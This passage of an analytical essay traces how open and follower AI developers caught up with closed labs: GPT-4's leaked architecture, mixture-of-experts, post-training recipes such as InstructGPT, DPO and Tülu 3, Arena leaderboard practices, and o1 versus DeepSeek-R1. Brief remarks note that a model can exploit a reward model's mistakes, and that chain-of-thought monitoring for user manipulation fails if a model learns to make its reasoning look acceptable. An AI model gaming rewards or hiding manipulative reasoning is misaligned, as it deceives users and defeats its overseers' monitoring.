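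Cottier gave a 65 per cent chance that Google would release fewer of its best-performing language models. This also looks right. Google released the weights of T5 in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021, but its more recent open models are small. A former Google engineer had told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason for holding models back. Cottier expected commercial motives to grow stronger, and Jeff Dean's reported instructions to Google's researchers in February 2023 fit that expectation better. Two correct forecasts at 65 and 70 per cent are too few to show whether he was well calibrated, though he could have been more confident.

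His third forecast was that open developers would keep copying closed ones for at least five more years, until about the end of 2027. He based it on a 70 per cent chance that a developer willing to share its models would stay within a year of the frontier, and an 80 per cent chance that, if so, demand from groups without access would persuade a richer developer to help them. Together these give a probability of only about 56 per cent. The forecast is holding up with about a year to go. In early 2026, open-weight models were only about four to six months behind on Epoch AI's general index.

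Cottier was less successful at predicting who would do the copying. He suggested Meta as one candidate, but Chinese developers have taken over much of that role, and Meta now keeps its most capable models closed. He also expected front-runners to stay more than two years ahead of other developers. That prediction is hard to judge because he didn't specify which developers he meant, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap to much less than two years.

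He thought the copying would more likely than not decline sharply after five years, either because the leaders had moved out of reach or because the open developers had decided that releasing their models was too dangerous. Alibaba and Meta have already begun to hold back their best models, but Alibaba, at least, seems to have done so mainly because it needs the revenue, which was not one of his two reasons.

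## GPT-4's undisclosed architecture and how rivals matched it

By Cottier's estimates, hiding GPT-4's recipe should have delayed a capable follower by only a few weeks, unless the recipe contained a major new idea. Such an idea was most likely to be in the architecture. Outsiders believe GPT-4 is a *mixture of experts*, a model with many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. Google had published this design by 2021, and rivals later matched GPT-4 both with and without it.

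### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of an ordinary Transformer has two parts. Attention combines information from a token and the tokens before it, and a *feed-forward network* then processes each token separately. Researchers call such a model *dense* because every token uses every parameter. Doubling the size of a dense model roughly doubles the computation needed for each token, both in training and in use.

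A mixture of experts replaces most of the feed-forward networks with many smaller ones, the *experts*, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the whole procedure for the open-weight model that DeepSeek released in December 2024:

1. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *u*. Each expert *i* has its own list of numbers, *eᵢ*, which training adjusts.
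2. The router combines the two lists into a score between 0 and 1, *sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)*, which measures how well the expert suits the token.
3. It keeps the 8 highest of the 256 scores.
4. It divides each of these by their sum, which gives 8 weights, *gᵢ*, that add up to 1.
5. The 8 chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results:

*output = u + shared(u) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(u)*

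Here *shared* is one extra expert that processes every token. The other 248 experts do no work on this token, so the model's total size no longer determines its cost per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, about one in 18. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule its training compute was about

*6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.*

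A dense model of the same total size would have needed 18 times as much.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train than dense ones. The router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small bias to each expert's score, lowering it after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens and raising it when the expert received too few. Experts also sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek found that its chips would spend about as long communicating as computing, so it had to write a new schedule that did both at once.

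### What was public before GPT-4

Google used a mixture of experts for machine translation in GShard in 2020 (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025). In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Google researchers Fedus and Zoph simplified the routing and reported pretraining up to seven times faster with the same computing resources. They scaled the design to a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3, and released their code and trained models.

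Followers could therefore read about the idea and run it two years before GPT-4 came out, but they didn't know whether GPT-4, then the best model, used it.

### The unofficial account of GPT-4

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says it outlined GPT-4's rumoured design in January 2023, two months before the launch. In June George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the PyTorch programming library, replied that he might have heard the same.

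The fullest account came on 10 July from Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. SemiAnalysis sold the article to subscribers, but a copy of the paid text was online within a day. It contains these figures:

| Item | Unofficial figure for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion, in 120 layers |
| Experts | 16, of about 111 billion parameters each, with 2 used per token |
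| Parameters used per token | About 280 billion |
| Training data | About 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats |
| Hardware | About 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days |
| Training compute | About 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Cost of the final run | About $63 million, at $1 per chip-hour |

OpenAI has not confirmed any of this, although The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) called the rumours credible. Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree about the number of experts, but their totals are nearly the same, at 1.76 and 1.8 trillion parameters.

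The figures are consistent with each other. At six operations per parameter per token, training 280 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. 25,000 A100s running at a third of their top speed for 95 days would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵. This consistency doesn't confirm the account, because someone who knew a few of the numbers could have calculated the others.

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. It calls this a rough estimate from public information, and says it had much less information than for most models. That information may include the leak, so the estimate's close agreement with the leak isn't strong confirmation. The estimate indicates the scale of the run, but not whether GPT-4 has 16 experts, eight or none.

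### Four models that caught up

Patel and Wong expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match GPT-4 "in the near term". The table gives the scores that developers reported for their own models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each prompt included five worked examples.

| Model | Date | Months after GPT-4 | Design | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
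| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | Undisclosed | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 86.4 |
| Google's Gemini Ultra | December 2023 (announced) | 9 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 83.7 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 | Undisclosed | About 1.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 86.8 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | Dense | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 21 | Mixture of experts | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 87.1 |

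Gemini Ultra is the least clear match. Google advertised a score of 90.0, which the model reached by answering each question 32 times and usually choosing the majority answer. With the method in the table, it scored lower than GPT-4.

GPQA Diamond is a harder test of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25 per cent. In Epoch AI's own tests, Claude 3 Opus scored 48 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51, against 33 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 30, and Anthropic's Claude 2 had already reached 35 in July 2023. The scores barely separate the models of 2023, so they don't establish when a rival first matched GPT-4, though they do show that Opus and Llama had passed it.

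OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after its release. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, compares Llama 3.1 405B with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and Llama scored higher on 14 of the 16 tests. Meta released Llama 3.1 16 months after the original GPT-4, but the version it beat was only six months old.

The compute column's figure for Claude 3 Opus can't be evidence that matching GPT-4 took about as much compute as GPT-4 did, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. Meta and DeepSeek published enough to calculate their compute. Meta's figure lies within Epoch's interval for GPT-4, so Meta may have used no more compute than OpenAI. DeepSeek used about a sixth of Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4, 21 months after GPT-4's release.

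### Matching GPT-4 without experts

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta considered a mixture of experts but decided against it "to maximize training stability". It kept close to the design of its previous models and credited its gains mainly to better data and larger scale. The leaked account of GPT-4 had been public for a year when the model came out, so Meta almost certainly knew of the alternative. The model's success shows that a follower didn't need GPT-4's architecture to match GPT-4.

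Meta's choice still made Llama more demanding to run. The model uses all 405 billion parameters for each token, about 1.4 times as many as GPT-4 if the unofficial figure is right, and the chips must read every one from memory each time they generate a token. Patel and Wong calculated that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could generate text at a comfortable reading speed only for dense models of up to about 300 billion parameters. They thought OpenAI had chosen a mixture of experts mainly to make GPT-4 cheap enough to serve. They also wrote that dense models "will not scale further", but Meta proved them wrong about training.

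If they were right about OpenAI's motive, withholding the architecture affected followers' prices more than their models' abilities. Meta switched to a mixture of experts in its next generation, Llama 4, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

### What published expert designs did for cost

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B trained on nearly the same number of tokens, 14.8 and 15.6 trillion, but DeepSeek-V3 needed about one-eleventh as many operations because it used 37 billion parameters per token, while Llama used 405 billion. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China.

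Before post-training, DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's Llama on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison, scoring 87.1 per cent against 84.4 on MMLU and 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama was slightly better at predicting a held-out collection of ordinary text, so part of DeepSeek's advantage probably came from its training data, in which the company had raised the share of mathematics and code. On a set of difficult prompts, a model acting as judge rated the chat version's answers above the original GPT-4's about 86 per cent of the time.

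The mixture-of-experts design accounts for only part of the savings. DeepSeek also did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with the usual 16 bits, and it compressed the attention layers. These changes reduce chip-hours and memory rather than the number of operations.

DeepSeek built on public work. It cites GShard and Switch Transformer. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* argues that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough, because many papers on mixture-of-experts models had appeared during 2024. Mistral had released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4 came out. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token.

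The followers also ended up with a different design from the one OpenAI supposedly used. If the leak is accurate, GPT-4 used about 16 per cent of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses under 6 per cent. The leaked text mentions research in which 64 to 128 experts worked better than 16, and suggests that OpenAI chose the smaller number because it was safer for such a large run and easier to serve. If OpenAI had published its architecture in March 2023, some followers might have copied the 16 large experts, just as Meta copied GPT-3's inefficient balance between size and data. Others would have been spared months of doubt about whether the approach worked. We can't tell which effect would have been larger.

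### Where the time went

A follower that wanted to match GPT-4 in 2023 had to obtain chips, connect them into a cluster, learn to run it reliably, find a training recipe and carry out the final training run. Nobody has published a full timetable for any of the four models, and several of these steps overlap, so the 16 months that Meta took can't be divided exactly among them. But the sources give a rough idea of how long each step took.

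SemiAnalysis estimated in July 2023 that a company could repeat GPT-4's pretraining in about 55 days with about 8,000 H100s, for $21.5 million. It expected nine companies to have more H100s than that by the end of the year, and Meta to have over 100,000. If these estimates were accurate, most well-funded followers had too few H100s for such a run for much of 2023. Google was an exception because it makes its own chips.

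Meta moved its training from a research cluster to its production data centres and wrote its own version of the software that chips use to communicate. Over 54 days of Llama's pretraining, on up to 16,000 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, mostly because of faulty hardware. Automatic systems dealt with all but three of these stops, which needed significant intervention by staff. Meta's machines were training for over 90 per cent of the time, compared with little more than half during the OPT-175B run two years earlier. Meta gained this skill by running large jobs on its own equipment, and could have learned only some of it from a paper about OpenAI's machines. GPT-4's own run was apparently inefficient, partly because of "an absurd number of failures", according to the leaked text.

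**The final run.** Meta's chips each performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 of them would take

*3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁶ seconds,*

or 67 days without interruptions. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 54 days. A paper could have shortened Meta's run only by persuading it to adopt a cheaper design. At GPT-4's estimated compute, the same chips would have finished in 37 days, a month sooner.

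Choosing the model's size was easier than the rest of the work. Meta trained many small models, none with more than about one four-thousandth of the final run's compute, and fitted a curve to the results. This gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. It found its data mixture similarly, by training small models on different mixtures. About half the final text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code, and 8 per cent in languages other than English. Knowing GPT-4's data proportions and filters might have spared Meta part of this search.

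Ideas that a lab has to test on larger models take more compute. DeepSeek tested whether its model would learn better by predicting two tokens at a time instead of one. It trained one model with the change and one without, first at a small size and then with about 229 billion parameters. By the usual rule, these four runs took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, or 5 per cent of the compute for V3's final training run. The change helped on most tests, and at the larger size it raised the score on a set of programming problems from 44.5 to 53.7 per cent. Twenty experiments like this would use as much compute as the final run. DeepSeek's report lets its readers skip such experiments for the ideas it covers, and a full GPT-4 paper could have done the same in 2023.

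DeepSeek also appears to have spent much longer developing the methods behind V3 than training it. It published its mixture-of-experts method in January 2024 and used it in V2 that May and in V3 that December. V3's final training run took less than two of those 11 months, although DeepSeek was also working on other things over that period.

### The case that size and compute mattered most

A developer has to order chips and raise money long before it trains a model, so it needs to know roughly how much of each is required. In March 2023 followers could see GPT-4's exam results but not whether they had taken $10 million worth of computing or $1 billion. With an official figure, followers would have known, and investors would have known that tens of millions of dollars, plus the cost of experiments and staff, could produce a model of this standard. On this view, a good team could work out the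 architecture and training settings once it had the chips, but ordering too few chips could delay it for months.

Patel and Wong's article supports part of this. They argued that OpenAI was hiding the architecture because it was "replicable", and that the cost of a training run was trivial for the largest companies. In their view, the only real limit was building a cluster big enough to finish a run soon enough for people to learn from the results and adjust the design. A follower that believed this would have wanted to start building one immediately.

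But SemiAnalysis published its figures less than four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. If those figures were about right and followers believed them, hiding the compute delayed their chip orders by at most four months. The delay was probably shorter, especially for Meta, which was already buying chips in enormous numbers. Smaller companies had more reason to wait for a reliable figure before spending, and were less able to get chips quickly once they decided.

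A strong follower such as Meta could also have estimated how much compute it needed to reach the scores in OpenAI's report, using the method it applied to Llama. Meta trained models with up to 10²² operations to work out how test scores rise with compute, then extended the trend more than a thousandfold to Llama's scale. Its forecast for a set of school science questions was only slightly below Llama's actual score. A university group or a new company couldn't have done this as well, because it would have lacked the earlier large models and the compute for the trials.

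The figure has also become less useful over time. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest AI data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month. A company with a site like that can train several versions of a model that size and see which works best.

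## Withheld post-training recipes and the chat-quality gap

To match GPT-4's exam scores, followers needed many chips and a good pretraining recipe. Chatbot users also care whether a model does what they ask, which depends heavily on post-training. OpenAI described its post-training method in March 2022, nearly nine months before it released ChatGPT, and has published few details since. Followers spent the next two years reconstructing the unpublished methods, first by training models to imitate ChatGPT's answers and later by developing their own recipes.

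### What OpenAI published in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers.
2. The resulting model wrote between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. OpenAI then trained a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score, to agree with the rankings.
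3. The assistant answered about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the assistant so that it produced high-scoring answers more often.

For each pair of answers, the reward model's training minimised

*loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

Here *r* is the score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer. If both answers get the same score, the probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 88 per cent and the loss falls to 0.13.

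A model trained only to get high scores can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI therefore penalized the assistant more the further its answers moved from those it would have given after the first stage. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at several standard tests.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. Both models have 175 billion parameters and the same pretraining, so the difference comes from post-training alone. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3. The first and third stages of the largest model's post-training took less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's training compute.

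OpenAI's InstructGPT paper was close to a full recipe, though OpenAI did not release the data. It gave the size of each dataset, the mix of tasks and the main settings. It also described how OpenAI had chosen about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, services that other companies could also use.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said only that the method was the same as InstructGPT's, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The GPT-4 report did not disclose how many examples and comparisons OpenAI had used, in what mixture, or how many times it had collected new comparisons and retrained. The report also did not explain how OpenAI filtered out poor data or which internal tests it used to decide whether to keep a change.

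Meta supplied some of the missing post-training details in its July 2023 paper on Llama 2. It had collected more than a million human comparisons of model responses, trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and gone through five successive versions of the chat model. OpenAI had described 33,000 ranking tasks for InstructGPT, so followers could infer that a good chat model might need far more human data, but Meta didn't release its data either.

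### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Followers could also take a shortcut by training on text generated by closed models. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. Later that month a team from several universities trained Vicuna, based on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

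*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of claim by training models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

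Results on standard tests were very different. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20 per cent correctly before imitation training and 15 per cent afterwards, compared with ChatGPT's 31. More imitation data didn't help with general knowledge, coding or problem solving, but a larger base model did. Narrow imitation worked better, with the model getting 27 per cent right after training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of the same kind of factual question.

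The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 per cent of the time, the imitation with the most training did so 81 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT itself did so 83 per cent of the time on a second attempt. One imitation explained a reinforcement learning method in a well-organised answer that sounded authoritative but was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise can easily miss such errors.

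These results suggest that a chat model's style was never much of a secret, since anyone could copy it from a few thousand conversations. But Gudibande and colleagues studied only the simplest form of imitation, and didn't use ChatGPT to judge answers, which other teams soon found more useful. ChatGPT's pretraining may also have included some of the test questions, and the study used a base model's size as a measure of its quality. They concluded that a lab with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's behaviour without paying people to write training data.

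### Preference training without a reward model

Alpaca and Vicuna skipped the second and third stages of OpenAI's method, which are harder to run. PPO needs a separate reward model, and the assistant must keep generating new answers throughout training. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers:

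*loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )*

In this formula, π is the probability the model gives a whole answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, but *β ln(π/π₀)* replaces the score. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 7.4 times more likely and the rejected one 7.4 times less likely. The logarithms are then about 2 and −2, so the value inside σ becomes 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.51.

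In October 2023 a team at Hugging Face used DPO, a published training method, to build Zephyr from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model. The team needed no human raters because GPT-4 had rated the answers used in training. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on a conversation test marked by GPT-4, ahead of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at 6.86. DPO and GPT-4's ratings had replaced much of Meta's expensive human data, at least on a test that GPT-4 also marked. Zephyr remained weak at mathematics and at following precise instructions.

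Followers also had to do a lot of tuning to use the formula. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried several versions on a model whose average score was 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered the score to 55.2. A version that divides each logarithm by the length of the answer, to offset raters' preference for long answers, scored between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on the settings. A lab that keeps its settings secret therefore withholds something useful. But one such run on their 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on eight chips, so a follower could try many settings.

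### An open recipe

Lambert and his team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Tülu 3 to close the gap between open and closed post-training. They noted that, as of November 2024, none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its post-training data. So even developers who released their weights were withholding this data.

They first trained a specialist model for each skill, such as mathematics or coding, to see how high its score could go, and then combined the data. The final mixture had about 940,000 prompts with answers, many of them from GPT-4o. The preference stage used about 354,000 pairs of answers, which GPT-4o judged on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The last stage rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer could check. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the first two stages took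 about 4,400 chip-hours, or less than $10,000 at $2 an hour. This leaves out the last stage and all the trials, which probably cost far more.

Lambert and colleagues released the data, code and weights, and also described what hadn't worked, including rejection sampling, in which a model writes many answers and is trained on the best. Meta and other developers had used it, but the Ai2 team gained little for the compute it required. They found that the method needs a strong judge and that publicly available models can struggle to pick the best answer. They also thank John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, for "extremely useful advice" of a kind few university groups could have obtained.

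Meta, Ai2 and Nous Research all post-trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. Ai2's version, Tülu 3, averaged 76.2 on the 12 measures that guided its development, compared with 74.1 for Meta's version and 68.5 for Nous Research's Hermes 3. On seven tests that Ai2 hadn't looked at while building Tülu 3, Meta's version scored 51.3, Tülu 3 47.2 and Hermes 3 43.1. Meta may have used some of those tests during its own development, which could favour its version.

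Tülu 3's lead over Meta's version on the development tests comes entirely from two measures: safety and AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges chat answers. Meta's version was slightly ahead on the average of the other ten. The lead is also smaller than the variation due to chance. When the Ai2 team ran the first stage three times with different random starting points, the averages ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. An open recipe had come close to Meta's, but probably hadn't beaten it.

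### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, measures chat quality by asking users. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores like those of chess players, so that a model *d* points ahead of another should win a share of

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

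of their contests. Stanford's AI Index tracks the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. The 2025 edition, in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* chapter, has the figures for January 2024 and February 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the other two, including the newest.

| Date | Closed model's lead in score | Closed model's approximate share of votes |
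|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8.04% | 65% |
| August 2024 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | 1.70% | 53% |
| March 2026 | 3.3% | 57% |

The vote shares are estimates that ignore ties, based on the leader's score of 1,503 for March 2026 and an assumed score of about 1,300 for the earlier dates. They are easier to interpret than the percentages because the Arena scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing any votes.

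The votes reflect which answers people like on prompts they choose themselves. Voters often can't check whether an answer is correct, and a confident, tidy style can mislead them, as it did Gudibande's crowd workers. Longer answers also tend to win. In August 2024 Arena's operators began publishing an additional ranking that adjusts for the estimated effect of length and formatting. Llama 3.1 405B moved up in that ranking, so some of the closed models' lead over it came from presentation.

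Developers can also influence the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately on Arena before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high, which is more than the entire gap in August 2024.

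The same paper estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that access to more of this data could raise performance on a test built from Arena prompts by up to 112 per cent. Private testing made Meta, an open-weight developer, look better, while the extra data mainly benefited closed labs. So it isn't clear whether these practices made the gap look larger or smaller than it was.

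### Recipe, base model or human data

The best evidence about what caused the gap comes from comparisons that change only the recipe or only the base model. Several of these are from the Tülu 3 experiments.

| What stayed the same | What changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base | Instruction data from Tülu 2 (2023) replaced with Tülu 3's | 63.6 → 72.6 |
| Tülu 3's instruction data | Base model enlarged from 8 to 70 billion parameters | 60.1 → 72.6 |
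| 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base | Meta's whole post-training replaced with Tülu 3's | 74.1 → 76.2 |
| The same base, on tests new to the Ai2 team | The same change | 51.3 → 47.2 |

A year of open work on instruction data added 9 points, compared with 12.5 points from using a base model nearly nine times as large, so the recipe mattered a great deal. The base model's quality also mattered, apart from its size. With the same instruction data, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 49.4 on competition mathematics, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 31.5.

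Followers' weaker base models probably explain most of the chat-quality gap in 2023. The basic recipe had been public since InstructGPT, and the imitation models behaved like ChatGPT but had less knowledge. The timing in 2024 also fits this explanation, since the Arena gap almost disappeared in August, a month after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model than any Llama 2. Meta had also improved its post-training, so the larger base model can't explain all of the change.

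The missing recipe was a bigger obstacle for groups that had a good base model but lacked a large company's data. Tülu 2's instruction data left the 70-billion-parameter Llama about 10 points behind Meta's finished version. That overstates the gap because this model skipped the preference stage, which added nearly 4 points in Tülu 3. A gap of around 6 or 7 points would still be substantial, and the Ai2 team didn't close most of it until November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. A detailed account of OpenAI's data mixture and tests might have saved them much of that time.

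The price of human preference data was a separate obstacle. At $15 an hour, the rate Gudibande's team paid its crowd workers, and five minutes per comparison, a million comparisons would cost $1.25 million in wages, before any fee to the company supplying the workers. Meta could easily afford that, but most universities could not. Even if followers had learned from a paper how many comparisons to buy, they would still have had to pay for them.

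Model judges removed much of this cost. Lambert and colleagues tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as well as GPT-4o, so a follower didn't need a closed model for this step. Most open recipes still relied on closed models to write many of the answers, which the companies selling those models have increasingly tried to stop.

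Real users' prompts are harder to replace. OpenAI also trained two versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to either version's almost 80 per cent of the time, although InstructGPT had learned from far fewer examples. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to the narrow range of the public tasks, since customers mostly wanted the model to write or brainstorm. Ai2 found a partial substitute for users' prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. When Ai2 left WildChat out, the smaller Tülu 3 model's score on AlpacaEval 2 after the first stage of training fell from 12.4 to 7.5.

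At the largest size, the best open recipe also trailed most clearly in chat. The Tülu 3 model built on Llama 3.1 405B averaged 80.7 on the development tests, about a point below GPT-4o, but on AlpacaEval 2 it scored 51.4 against GPT-4o's 65.0. The two models have different bases, so it's unclear from these scores how much of the difference came from OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so outsiders can't apply Tülu 3's recipe to it and compare the results.

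## Hidden reasoning methods, model outputs and restricted models

OpenAI published the basic method behind ChatGPT before launching it. With o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, it withheld both the training method and most of the reasoning text. Copying o1 took far less extra compute than copying GPT-4, so a lack of compute is less likely to explain any delay in matching o1.

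### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9 per cent of the 2024 problems, o1-preview 45 per cent and o1 74 per cent.

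The announcement described the method in a few sentences. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem. OpenAI did not disclose what it had rewarded, which base model it had used or how much compute the training took. OpenAI's safety document for o1, the system card (OpenAI, 2024), describes the training in much the same general terms.

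Users saw a model-written summary of each chain of thought, though OpenAI published o1-preview's reasoning on several sample problems. OpenAI argued that developers may be able to read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is manipulating the user, but only if the model writes its thoughts freely and hasn't been trained to make them look acceptable. Thoughts written this way may include things users shouldn't see, which was one reason OpenAI hid them. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

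The safety argument explains why OpenAI hid the reasoning text from users, but not why it withheld the training method. Competition explains both, because rivals could have trained their own models on the text.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 and explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it had trained the model. It first built a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), works as follows:

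1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, keeping its reasoning separate from its final answer.
2. A program marks each answer. For mathematics it compares the result with the known solution, and for code it runs test cases. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does using the right format. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward, *rᵢ*, with the rewards of the whole group:

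*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)*

4. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. A cap limits how far each update can go, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The developer therefore needs problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

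DeepSeek published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before OpenAI announced o1. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, normally trains a second network, often as large as the assistant, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with many more answers per question, because it depends entirely on comparing them. In DeepSeek's test on a small model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its default setting but nearly matched it after tuning. GRPO mainly saved memory and trial runs, so a follower could probably have managed without it.

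Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches without having been shown how. But its answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. DeepSeek made R1 by adding further stages, including training on about 800,000 examples and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

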